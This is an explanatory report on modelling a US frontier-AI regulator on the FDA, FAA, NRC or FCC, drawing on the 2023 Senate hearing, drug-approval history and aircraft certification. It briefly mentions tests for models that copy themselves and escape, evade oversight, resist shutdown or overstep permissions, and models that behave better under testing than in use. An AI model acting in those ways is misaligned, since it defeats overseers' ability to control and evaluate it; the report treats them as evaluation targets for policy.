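# FDA, FAA, NRC and FCC as templates for an AI regulator

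## The proposals for an AI agency and the terms they use

Since 2023, AI executives, researchers and US senators have called for a federal agency to oversee the most capable AI models, usually citing an existing agency as a template. The four usual templates are the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Each controls entry to its field differently, so the choice of template determines much of what an AI developer would have to show, to whom, and when. The United States has not yet adopted any of them for AI. Fortune (2026) reported that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review before release and avoided formal licensing.

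Much of the argument goes back to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience and a long-standing critic of AI methods; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above some threshold of capabilities (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

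Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Altman first asked for an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. Marcus wanted a safety review like the FDA's before anyone releases a system to 100 million people, a nimble agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them, and public funding for safety research.

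Montgomery disagreed with both. IBM's position was that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone, and when Senator Lindsey Graham asked her whether there should be an agency, she said she didn't think so. (She later told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for one.)

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, published a policy blueprint that endorsed Altman's call for licensing and extended it to data centres. Inside Privacy reported that on 8 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chair and its senior Republican, announced a legislative framework that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Microsoft wrote in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* that the framework included many of the company's own principles.

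### What the agency would regulate

Senator Mazie Hirono objected to IBM's position because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule about uses gives a regulator little guidance about the tool. She was describing a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of tasks, most of which its maker did not fix in advance. Developers used to build a separate, smaller model for each job, such as translation, and train it on labelled examples. A model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, learns from billions of pages of text and can then do tasks that nobody prepared it for.

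A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a law that listed frontier models by name would soon be out of date. Microsoft thought existing law adequate for most applications of AI. For example, a bank that discriminates when it grants mortgages breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. Microsoft made an exception for frontier models, partly because one model can support so many different applications. It also said in its blueprint that larger models had shown abilities it had neither predicted nor been able to observe at smaller scale, and that it had sometimes learned a model's outer limits only by releasing it to users under controls. Fortune (2023) quoted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, as saying that a new agency would best implement the new rules frontier models needed.

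Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman how the law should define a frontier model, and Altman offered two definitions. The easier one uses a compute threshold, so that a rule applies to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. He expected the amount to need revision, since better algorithms achieve the same capabilities with less computation. He preferred to list the capabilities that would bring a model under the licensing regime, though he thought this was harder. When pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Microsoft took the same view of the trade-off and proposed starting with compute and moving to capabilities "in short order".

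For a compute threshold, a developer can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it starts and report the figure to the regulator. A model's abilities cannot be calculated in the same way, so a capability threshold requires capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous. At the hearing, Altman gave the example of testing whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's systems. By Microsoft's account, outside testers at the Alignment Research Center had already checked whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight and resist shutdown, and had concluded that the models of early 2023 were not capable enough to do so. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, nonetheless described the science of evaluation as in its infancy in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024).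 Smith favoured making rigorous evaluation a condition of a licence, and accepted that much of the method still needed inventing.

### Five powers under one word

Altman and the senators used "license" for nearly everything they wanted an agency to do. The word covers at least five powers, and Congress could grant any of them without the others.

The first is product approval, in which the regulator reviews evidence about a particular product and must agree before anyone may sell it. For example, a pharmacy cannot stock a new prescription medicine until the FDA approves it. Lawyers call this premarket approval, and there are also less strict forms of review. *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes how the FDA regulates medical devices according to risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale, most in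 the middle class need a notification to the FDA, and most in the highest class need its approval.

Certifying a design means finding that it meets an existing written standard. For example, a laboratory tests a toaster, and the manufacturer may then put the laboratory's mark on every toaster it builds to the same design. Certification depends much more than approval does on having an agreed standard. Marcus, describing the FDA model to Hirono, spoke of a developer making the case that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. A panel of qualified reviewers can judge such a case even without a complete list of requirements.

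A licence in the strict sense is granted to whoever carries on an activity. A driving licence, for example, lets the driver use any number of cars, subject to conditions. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, traced the idea to the 1217 revision of Magna Carta, which barred anyone from transferring crown lands without a licence. His later example was an English statute of 1552 that required licences for alehouses because of the disorders in them. He wrote that a licence excludes everyone who lacks one and makes the holder answerable for how the business behaves.

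Allocation differs because the regulator is sharing out something scarce. A town with twenty market pitches has to turn away the twenty-first trader, even if her stall is sound. The fifth power is withdrawing permission after it has been given, as when a health inspector closes a restaurant that opened lawfully. The regulator can take away the operator's licence or make the maker recall the product.

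Once these powers are distinguished, the 2023 proposals look less alike than they sounded. Altman's answer to Kennedy combined a revocable operator's licence with pre-deployment tests that came close to product approval. Marcus asked for product approval and recall. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework focused mostly on the company. According to a summary from Senator Blumenthal's office, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with the oversight body, and their licences would depend on maintaining programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. Requiring a company to run a testing programme is a much weaker control than having a regulator judge the resulting model.

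Microsoft wanted three licences, one to develop a highly capable model, one to deploy it, and one to operate the data centre where either happens. It based the data centre licence partly on telecommunications and partly on banking, where the law requires banks to know who their customers are. In GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* Brad Smith explained licensing as meaning that the agency "is informed of the testing" before deployment, which is notification. Microsoft's written blueprint went further and proposed safety requirements to meet before release and a licence to deploy.

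The choice of power also determines when the government can step in. An agency that only approves finished models has no control over training, and Gregory Smith pointed out that a thief or a rival state could steal a frontier model from a badly secured computing cluster before any developer applied to release it. He described a series of licences to address this. Microsoft would need one for its data centre, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer the model to customers. He also acknowledged that a single licence, granted at the start with conditions that apply throughout, might achieve the same result.

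Developers keep changing their models after release. Under product approval, every change raises the question of whether the model is still the one the regulator approved, whereas an operator's licence lets the regulator allow changes and monitor the firm. Allocation was the only power that neither Altman nor Microsoft requested, though Wheeler replied to Altman that licences end up protecting the businesses that hold them, whatever their original purpose.

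### The four agencies

Each agency combines these powers differently. The FDA approves medicines and the riskiest medical devices before companies may sell them. At the hearing, it was at least part of Marcus's model, since he thought an AI agency would probably need elements of several agencies. The FAA certifies aircraft designs and the organisations that build and fly aircraft. NTIA mentioned it only for its system of collecting safety reports, which it likened to the FDA's database of adverse incidents. The NRC licenses the companies that build and run nuclear reactors. Graham and Senator Peter Welch both cited it because nobody may simply decide to build a reactor, and Altman told Welch it was "a great analogy". The FCC licenses use of the radio spectrum and sets technical standards for devices that emit radio signals. When Hirono asked whether the witnesses had a system like the FCC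 in mind, Altman did not pick an agency. He said that he wanted licensing for the far more powerful systems still to come, and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

### Three questions for any template

The senators' doubts come down to three, and each applies to all four agencies.

One question for an AI agency is whether it would have a definable product with measurable risks. Ossoff told Altman at the hearing that any law would have to define what it regulates. A drug has a formula and a reactor has a site, but *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) counts the difficulty of defining the product among the reasons why approval fits frontier AI poorly. Marcus gave an example that illustrates this difficulty, though he used it to argue for review. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing plugins for ChatGPT, an outside programmer had built Auto-GPT, open-source software that let such systems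 access source code and the internet. Marcus wanted an external agency to be satisfied about the security risks before that kind of release. But it is not obvious whether the agency should have examined the model, the plugins or Auto-GPT, or which of the people involved should have applied.

An AI regulator may have difficulty employing people able to judge the product. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies' scientists would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. According to Gregory Smith, the expertise is in industry and academia, with little of it in the federal government. The legislature even looked to a company it would be regulating for the names of possible regulators. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, and Altman replied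 that he loved his current job and offered to send recommendations of qualified people.

In 2023, the strongest part of the case for an agency seemed to be that the firms were few and visible enough to oversee. Altman said that only a small number of companies could train true frontier models, because of the resources required, and that having fewer to watch had some benefit. The resources are also hard to hide, which is why Microsoft recommended data centres as a control point. The supercomputer it built for OpenAI in Iowa had more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors when it opened in 2020.

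Booker raised the matter and was more worried than reassured. So was Marcus, who saw a risk that a handful of companies would shape what people believe, and a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. He warned that rules only the largest companies could follow would keep small ones out and change little else. Altman agreed about small firms and wanted the pressure to fall on companies like his own. Hawley thought that American agencies had normally been captured over the past century, and proposed letting people sue AI companies in federal court instead. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the framework that Hawley and Blumenthal announced that September included both a licensing regime and, as its second pillar, legal accountability for harms.

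## Drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration

People who want a regulator to judge an AI model before the public can use it usually cite the FDA as an example. A company needs the agency's permission even to begin testing a medicine on people. Carpenter and Ezell, of Harvard University, call this approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step.

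### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

A company with a new molecule that might treat diabetes first tests it on animals. Before any person takes it, the company needs the FDA to accept it as an Investigational New Drug. From then on, the agency knows that the molecule exists and which company is responsible for it. That company, called the sponsor, prepares the evidence and need not have discovered the drug.

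Human trials come in three phases. In Phase I for a diabetes drug, the company gives the drug to volunteers without diabetes to check for basic toxicity. Phases II and III enrol people with diabetes to find out whether the drug is safe and effective for them. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though less precisely.

Before a trial starts, the company and FDA staff agree on its endpoints, the outcomes that will determine whether the drug succeeded. People with diabetes want to live longer with fewer complications, but a trial that measured those outcomes could take many years. The FDA can therefore accept a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that tends to correlate with the real outcome. For diabetes, this might be a fall in A1C, a measure of average blood sugar. According to Carpenter and Ezell, most or all new drugs in some fields are now approved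 on the basis of surrogate endpoints. They note a long-running debate about the practice, since a drug can improve the measurement without helping the patient.

After the trials, the company submits a new drug application, a huge file containing the trial data, manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA staff analyze the company's data themselves, and the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) notes that they sometimes reach a different conclusion from the company. The agency then decides whether the drug is safe, meaning that its benefits for a particular disease outweigh its risks. A side effect that would be unacceptable in a sleeping pill may therefore be acceptable in a drug for a fatal cancer.

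After approval, the FDA often requires further studies, known as Phase IV trials. It also inspects factories, collects reports of harm from doctors, insurers and drug companies, and searches electronic health records for reactions linked to the drug. It can change the label or take the drug off the market. Medical devices in the highest risk class go through a similar sequence.

### The disasters behind the powers

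Congress built this system over most of a century, and it usually acted after a scandal. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 followed journalists' exposés of "patent medicines" with dangerous ingredients. It set rules for labels and let the federal government inspect drugs already on sale and remove them, but it gave nobody the power to stop a drug from going on sale. (Vaccines were an exception, because a 1902 law had already created something like a gate for them.)

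*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, opens with a medicine that killed more than 100 people in 1937 under the rules then in force. Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, and the company sent 633 crates around the country, mainly for children. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. Nobody tested it for toxicity until a month later, when doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths and an American Medical Association laboratory examined it. The FDA then put nearly all its inspectors and chemists to work recovering the remaining 234 gallons.

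Congress had favoured a drug safety law for some time before it passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But the FDA had only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and it could not demand proof that a drug worked.

Drug approval rules changed after thalidomide, which doctors in other countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States, where *Certified Safe* counts 17 abnormal births. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 required clinical trials for effectiveness as well as safety, and gave the agency 180 days to refuse a drug. The FDA therefore gained its most demanding test after a case it had handled well. A 2007 law required the agency to publish the analysis behind its approvals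 and companies to release some of their data.

### Why the tests and the veto depend on each other

Carpenter and Ezell argue that the power to require tests and the power to restrict market entry achieve more together than either does alone. Governments sometimes use only one of them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of some large models report test results, but didn't link the reports to any decision about release. A town that caps the number of taxis restricts entry without requiring any experiments.

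Without regulation, a drug company would stop testing once it felt confident enough to sell the drug. The FDA usually wants more evidence, so the company keeps testing, and it follows the agency's methods closely because the agency may not accept a badly run trial. The main cost of drug regulation therefore comes from the trials rather than the decision that follows them.

Drug companies also have to return to the FDA for approval of each new drug. The newest drugs earn the most, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the agency can raise its chance of approval and shorten the wait. Fines do less to discipline a rich firm, and the AI Now Institute observes that large technology companies often budget for them.

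The FDA has less hold over a company once its drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies, or 31 per cent. One year's approvals are a small sample, and some of the missing studies may only have been delayed. Still, the same companies had finished their trials when permission to sell depended on it. An AI regulator that approved models quickly and relied on promises of later study would be copying the part of the FDA's system with the weaker record.

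### A worked example of the trade-off

A regulator with a veto can err by approving a product that does harm or by holding back one that does good. Longer testing makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 new drugs are waiting for approval. Ninety are good, and each will save 100 lives a year while on sale. Ten are bad, and each will kill 500 people before it is withdrawn. Another year of trials would catch 8 of the 10 bad drugs and prevent 8 × 500 = 4,000 deaths. It would also delay the 90 good drugs by a year, and 90 × 100 = 9,000 people would die whom those drugs would have saved. The extra year would be a mistake, because it would lead to 5,000 more deaths than it prevented.

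Now suppose that 30 of the 100 drugs are bad and the trials catch the same share of them, which is 24. The extra year prevents 12,000 deaths and causes 7,000, so it is worth having. The deaths prevented equal the deaths caused when 20 of the 100 drugs are bad.

Whether the extra year of trials is worthwhile depends on the share of drugs that are bad, how many people each bad drug would kill, and how many bad drugs the trials catch. If each bad drug killed 50,000 people instead of 500, the year would break even with one bad drug for every 400 good ones. If each still killed 500 but the trials caught only one bad drug in ten, breaking even would take two bad drugs for every good one, because the delay does the same harm whether or not the trials work.

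Most people who want an FDA for AI believe that a bad frontier model could do enormous harm, which in the example justifies a long delay even if bad models are rare. Carpenter and Ezell mainly doubt whether anyone has a test that would catch such a model. Both could be right, in which case the delay might or might not be justified.

### The case for copying it

The idea of modeling an AI regulator on the FDA dates back to at least 2016, when the lawyer Andrew Tutt wrote a paper called "An FDA for Algorithms". In a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, he compared black-box algorithms to complex drugs because people can use both without knowing how they work. He also expected dangerous algorithms to cause crises like those that shaped the FDA, and wanted the country to learn from that history to avoid repeating it. The comparison has some merit because clinical trials measure a drug's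 effects on patients without requiring anyone to understand its mechanism.

Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop developed the idea in much more detail in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023). They interviewed 20 experts and studied how the FDA handles the highest-risk class of medical devices. They judged general-purpose models to be at least as complex as those devices and more novel, with risks that might be just as severe.

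Under Stein and Dunlop's plan, the developer would carry the burden of proof. It would notify the regulator before a large training run, document the model and its data, and obtain approval, with an outside audit, before release. Some products built on the model for high-risk uses would need a second approval. After release, developers would have to report incidents, including near misses, and restrict or retire a model that turned out to be harmful. The plan requires approval of the model itself because its risks can spread to everything built on it.

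They did not claim to have shown that the FDA's approach was the best one, and they listed its weaknesses. The cost of compliance could favour large companies. Device reviews assess safety and efficacy in narrow settings, so they may miss unexpected capabilities and risks to society as a whole. The regulator would also rely on industry for expertise.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that convened specialists in medicine, law and AI, found FDA-style review most workable for finished applications, where a regulator can ask whether a product does a particular job safely. It thought that it might be impossible to list the underlying model's possible harms in advance, so for models it suggested borrowing from how financial regulators treat systemic risk. It took no position on whether the United States needs a new agency.

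The institute most admired the FDA's role in generating information about drugs. Amy Kapczynski, a legal scholar who advised the project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Companies ran studies to reach the market, and doctors, researchers and the public learned from the results. The institute regards AI as similarly opaque today. It compares clinical trials with red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In red-teaming, the company generally chooses the tests and measures, and the testers look only for faults, whereas a drug trial must also show that the product works. The institute argues that nobody can weigh an AI system's risks against its benefits without evidence of the benefits, and that such evidence is mostly missing.

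This is a good argument for making companies produce evidence, but less clearly one for a veto. The institute itself says that documentation rules alone would be a great improvement on the present. Carpenter and Ezell's analysis provides the reason for a veto, which is that companies take more care over evidence when a sale depends on it. Requiring proof of benefit is also difficult, because developers of general-purpose models make few specific, testable claims.

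*Certified Safe* describes an approval scheme for AI developers that borrows mainly from aircraft certification. Like the FDA's process, the scheme requires experiments and gives the regulator a veto, but it begins earlier. A company planning a training run above a compute threshold would first need a Training Authorization. To get one, it would submit details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how the model's capabilities would develop, and the regulator would verify the agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for deployment, and the company would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that passed would receive a deployment card stating the conditions of legal use and the safeguards the company must maintain.

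This scheme depends on its list of requirements. *Certified Safe* names five main challenges, including writing requirements that are specific, testable and comprehensive, and designing reliable experiments to test them. It also raises the concerns that a company could use an uncertified model internally, that a compute threshold would catch harmless models, and that the process would slow American companies down.

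Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of today's AI, endorsed FDA-style approval for AI in the autumn of 2026. On 16 September he attended an AI briefing that Bernie Sanders led for senators (KUAR, *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed*, 2026). According to a Chinese account, he agreed with the FDA approach when it came up there (虎嗅网, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). He argued for it on a podcast on 6 October, as Shibu also reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). Hinton said that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least that requirement. He was not asking for a halt, and compared regulation to a steering wheel more than to a brake.

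In his comparison, Hinton says who should have to prove what, but not which evidence would be enough. Much of the billion dollars a drug company spends goes to trials with endpoints the FDA has accepted, but AI developers have no such endpoints. Tests can still reveal reasons not to release an AI model. IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had itself shelved its newest model after testing raised concerns about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions.

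### Six conditions for approval to work

Carpenter and Ezell set out six conditions that make drug approval possible, and asked in 2024 how well frontier AI met them.

A regulator needs an identifiable thing to approve. In medicine this is the molecule, and the law helps by defining categories such as a new molecular entity. This approach fits AI poorly because companies and users can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) or connect it to software that lets it use tools, and either change can alter the risk. These changes make it less clear what the regulator has approved and make evidence harder to pool. Reports from thousands of patients can be combined because the patients took the same drug, but reports about a much-modified model may concern several different systems. A regulator might also need to approve a model's training as well as its release, because a thief could steal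 and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed molecule can be stored without much danger.

The regulator also has to know which firms to watch. Drug developers are easy to identify because development is expensive and a company that wants a patent has to come forward to claim it. The developers of the main frontier AI models are also well known, at least for now, but they could become harder to identify if better algorithms let small organisations build powerful models. Less is known about the AI industry as a whole than about banks or drug makers, partly because it has not been regulated. Regulated companies set up compliance departments, which produce much of the information a regulator uses. The company that deploys a model is often not the one that trained it, so a hospital or a start-up may make choices that affect safety without knowing the model as well as its developer does.

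The third condition, a way to identify and measure the risks, is perhaps the hardest to meet, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established measurements of the damage and trials large enough to estimate how often it happens. With AI, people may be able to name a danger but not estimate its probability, a situation that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921. Other dangers may not have occurred to anyone. Red-teaming has the same limit as banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also learn in training to behave better during tests than it does in use, a worry that Hinton repeated in 2026.

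Approval works only if the regulator can see that the tests took place. The FDA has a record of each drug under study, and the hospitals, funders and statisticians involved in a trial all know about it. But companies still leave many trials unreported, and only 26 of the 85 commitments were fulfilled. AI developers receive even less oversight. They hesitate to share information about their models and may not write down all of their internal testing. By comparison, American bank regulators follow hundreds or thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter, and government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Of the six conditions, a law could do most to create this visibility. Congress could require developers to register their tests and admit inspectors, just as earlier laws made drug trials visible.

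Approval regulation also depends on development being hard to hide. Someone who invents a medicine outside the system will struggle to sell it, because insurers pay only for recognised products from recognised providers. Some people still get around this barrier by buying food supplements or growing their own cannabis. Large AI training runs are similarly hard to hide because they need data centres, and Carpenter and Ezell think detection is feasible as long as frontier training stays expensive. They worry more that a laboratory in a country with weaker rules could build a dangerous model, whose effects could spread across borders much more easily than those of a bad drug. Consistent rules across countries would therefore matter more for AI than for medicines.

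The last condition is that the drug industry has a manageable number of companies and the FDA does not police it alone. Doctors decide who takes a drug, insurers decide whether to pay for it, and injured patients can sue. The AI Now Institute calls this a second line of defence for cases where the agency's review was too weak. AI may also have few enough firms to oversee, but Carpenter and Ezell find its professional and legal institutions still at an early stage. The institute adds that the user of an AI system is often an employer, a bank or a police force, and the people affected may never learn that the system was used, much less be able to refuse it.

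Despite these objections, Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval cannot work. The FDA did not start with these conditions either. It had no veto over ordinary drugs in 1906, and its current methods developed alongside pharmacology, statistics and cancer research over most of a century. Medical device regulation took at least half a century to develop. Regulators can also learn from one another, as European drug regulators once required much less evidence than the FDA but later moved towards its standards. On this view, reporting rules and voluntary tests for AI are a way to find out what a later approval system should measure.

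This reply is weak because the FDA learned from disasters it could contain; inspectors could collect the remaining bottles of sulfanilamide, for example. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape, in which case a country could not wait for a crisis before legislating. IT之家 reports Hinton's guess that only a year or two remained before the situation became much worse. If he is even roughly right, an AI agency would have to either rely on immature tests or act too late.

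### The cost of waiting

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval is itself dangerous. It responds to a remark by Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, that companies might have to prove advanced models safe before release "just like an FDA drug", and it follows up a 2023 essay by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson. Its main example is the beta blocker propranolol. The FDA first approved the drug in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers led to thousands of deaths a year, and that FDA delays in general have led to tens of thousands a decade. It also cites the 1988 protests outside the agency, where AIDS patients and activists demanded experimental treatments, and the slow start of COVID testing.

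According to the essay, the pattern arises because the public blames officials when an approved drug kills people, but hardly anyone notices those who died while a good drug was under review. The essay calls these deaths, which would include the 9,000 in the invented example, an "invisible graveyard".

These harms are real, and supporters of an FDA for AI often leave them out. But the essay counts only the harm from delaying good drugs and omits the harm from approving dangerous ones. Europe had propranolol three years sooner, but it also had thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects. A fair account of the FDA's caution would weigh the patients who waited against the patients who escaped harm, who are just as hard to identify because nobody knows whom a rejected drug would have injured.

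The essay compares the 10 to 15 years that a typical drug needs with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model lasts. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration, including laboratory work and all the trials. The 1962 law gave the FDA 180 days for its own decision. Much of the remaining time goes on recruiting patients and following their outcomes, whereas testing a model does not involve waiting for an illness to run its course. The history of drug approval does not suggest that a model would need ten years of testing.

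Even a short delay could be expensive, though, and the critics are more convincing on this point. A three-month review takes up about 1 per cent of the life of a drug that sells for 20 years, but a quarter of the life of a model that is replaced after 12 months. Users can keep using the old model during the review, so they lose only the improvement the new one would bring. A patient with no other treatment loses much more. The essay says that delaying a frontier model could cost more than delaying a treatment, because it would affect the whole economy, but it does not estimate the cost. That depends on how much better each new model is, and a regulator also has most reason to review a model before release when the jump in ability is large.

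The objection about uses is harder to answer. The FDA approves a drug for a particular disease, but *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that a general-purpose model has "an infinite number of perfectly safe and often very valuable uses", along with some dangerous ones. The AI Now Institute and Carpenter and Ezell, who are much friendlier to regulation, ran into the same problem. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for a condition that is not on its label, but they are trained professionals with a duty to the patient, and usually no such professional decides how a person uses a model.

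This objection defeats a requirement that developers prove their models safe in general, but not a narrower one. A regulator could require evidence that a model gives no serious help with a biological weapon, for example, without examining the countless harmless things it can do. Altman proposed this kind of requirement to the Senate in 2023, with specific tests for dangerous capabilities. However, such tests would leave out much of what is distinctive about the FDA. The regulator would not weigh benefits against harms or ask whether the product worked, and a model could pass every test and still cause harm that the tests did not cover.

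The AI Now Institute's preference for reviewing applications of AI has the opposite weakness. A regulator could judge a medical chatbot fairly well because it would know the chatbot's purpose. But it would not review the use of the underlying model to plan a cyberattack, because the attacker would not submit that use for approval.

The essay raises two further objections. The first is the danger that only the largest companies could afford to follow the rules, which Marcus described to the Senate and which both the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute acknowledge. The second is constitutional. AI systems produce speech, so according to the essay, requiring approval for them would probably be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. The AI Now Institute lists the First Amendment among its unanswered questions.

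The essay proposes that, instead of requiring approval, the government support voluntary testing, common standards and a quick response to specific threats. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* replies that companies have already broken their voluntary commitments, and quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that "we cannot rely on the goodwill of AI companies". Under a voluntary scheme, each developer decides when it has tested enough, as drug companies did until 1938, and even a company that keeps its word has a reason to stop testing earlier than a regulator would.

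## Aircraft certification by the Federal Aviation Administration

An aircraft maker, like a drug company, needs government permission before it sells a new product, but it learns much earlier what it will have to prove. The company and the FAA agree on a list of written requirements, and the company then spends years showing that its design meets each one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, named the FAA as his template in June 2026, when he called for binding rules on frontier AI models.

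### Separate certificates for separate things

An airliner may carry passengers only while several certificates are in force. The type certificate covers the design, including its software and operating limits. The manufacturer needs a production certificate, which requires a quality system that can ensure each aircraft matches the design. Each aircraft then has its own airworthiness certificate, which stays valid only if the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require. The airline needs an air carrier certificate, which carries conditions on maintenance and training. Its pilots need their own certificates and a rating for each type of large jet they fly.

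Separate certificates let the FAA act on the part of the system that failed. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 because factory workers had not put back four bolts. Because the fault was in manufacturing, the FAA let MAX 9s fly again after inspections but capped the number of 737s Boeing could build each month.

Only some of this applies to AI. Copies of a model are identical, so no single copy can be badly built the way one aeroplane can. But a regulator could set different conditions for the company that trains a model, the company that builds a service on it, and the person who uses it.

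### From certification basis to grounding

When a company applies to certify a new airliner, the safety rules in force that day generally become its certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. The company and the FAA then agree on how the company will show that the design complies with each rule, by calculation, laboratory test, flight test or inspection. *Certified Safe* proposes the same method for AI.

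When an aircraft design uses technology that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design, and publishes them for comment. Boeing wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries in its 787, but the existing rules were written for older kinds of battery. In 2007 the FAA issued special conditions, one of which required a design that ruled out uncontrolled rises in temperature.

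In January 2013, batteries on two 787s overheated within ten days of each other, one of them on the ground in Boston. The FAA responded with an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order it issues when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design. A directive names the aircraft, the work they need and the deadline, and nobody may fly one that doesn't comply. Most directives require routine work, such as inspecting a bracket, and the agency takes public comments before issuing them. In an emergency it skips that step. US airlines had to stop flying the 787 at once and did not resume until the FAA approved a redesigned battery that spring.

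Meanwhile the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the FAA, investigated the Boston fire. The board can demand evidence but cannot write rules or fine anyone. It publishes a finding of probable cause and makes recommendations, which the FAA must answer. Its independence matters because the FAA may be part of the cause. In this case, the board faulted Boeing for not designing for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and the FAA for not noticing.

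The National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations can take years to become rules. A fuel tank explosion destroyed TWA Flight 800 in 1996 and killed 230 people. Within months the board recommended reducing the flammable vapour in fuel tanks, but the FAA did not finish a rule requiring this until 2008.

### One in a billion

The FAA's rules for large airliners require that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable" and that no single fault can cause it. FAA guidance defines "extremely improbable" as a probability of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

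The number comes from a rough calculation. Earlier airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. New designs were supposed to do no worse, so all their system failures together could cause one serious accident per 10 million hours. Engineers assumed that an airliner has about 100 different ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

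1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

No flight test could confirm such a rate, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years of continuous flying. The company has to argue for it instead, mainly with fault trees. Engineers start with a disaster and work backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, until they reach parts whose failure rates they can measure.

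Suppose an aircraft becomes uncontrollable only if all three of its hydraulic systems fail. If each system fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion, which just meets the target. If a single event that cuts all three sets of pipes also happens once in 10 million hours, the total risk is about 100 times the target, and better pumps would make almost no difference.

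Something like this happened in 1989, when an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew reached Sioux City by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, but 112 people died. The 787 battery is a milder example of the same weakness. Boeing had calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had two serious battery failures in its first 100,000. That is roughly 200 times the calculated rate, though two events give only a crude estimate.

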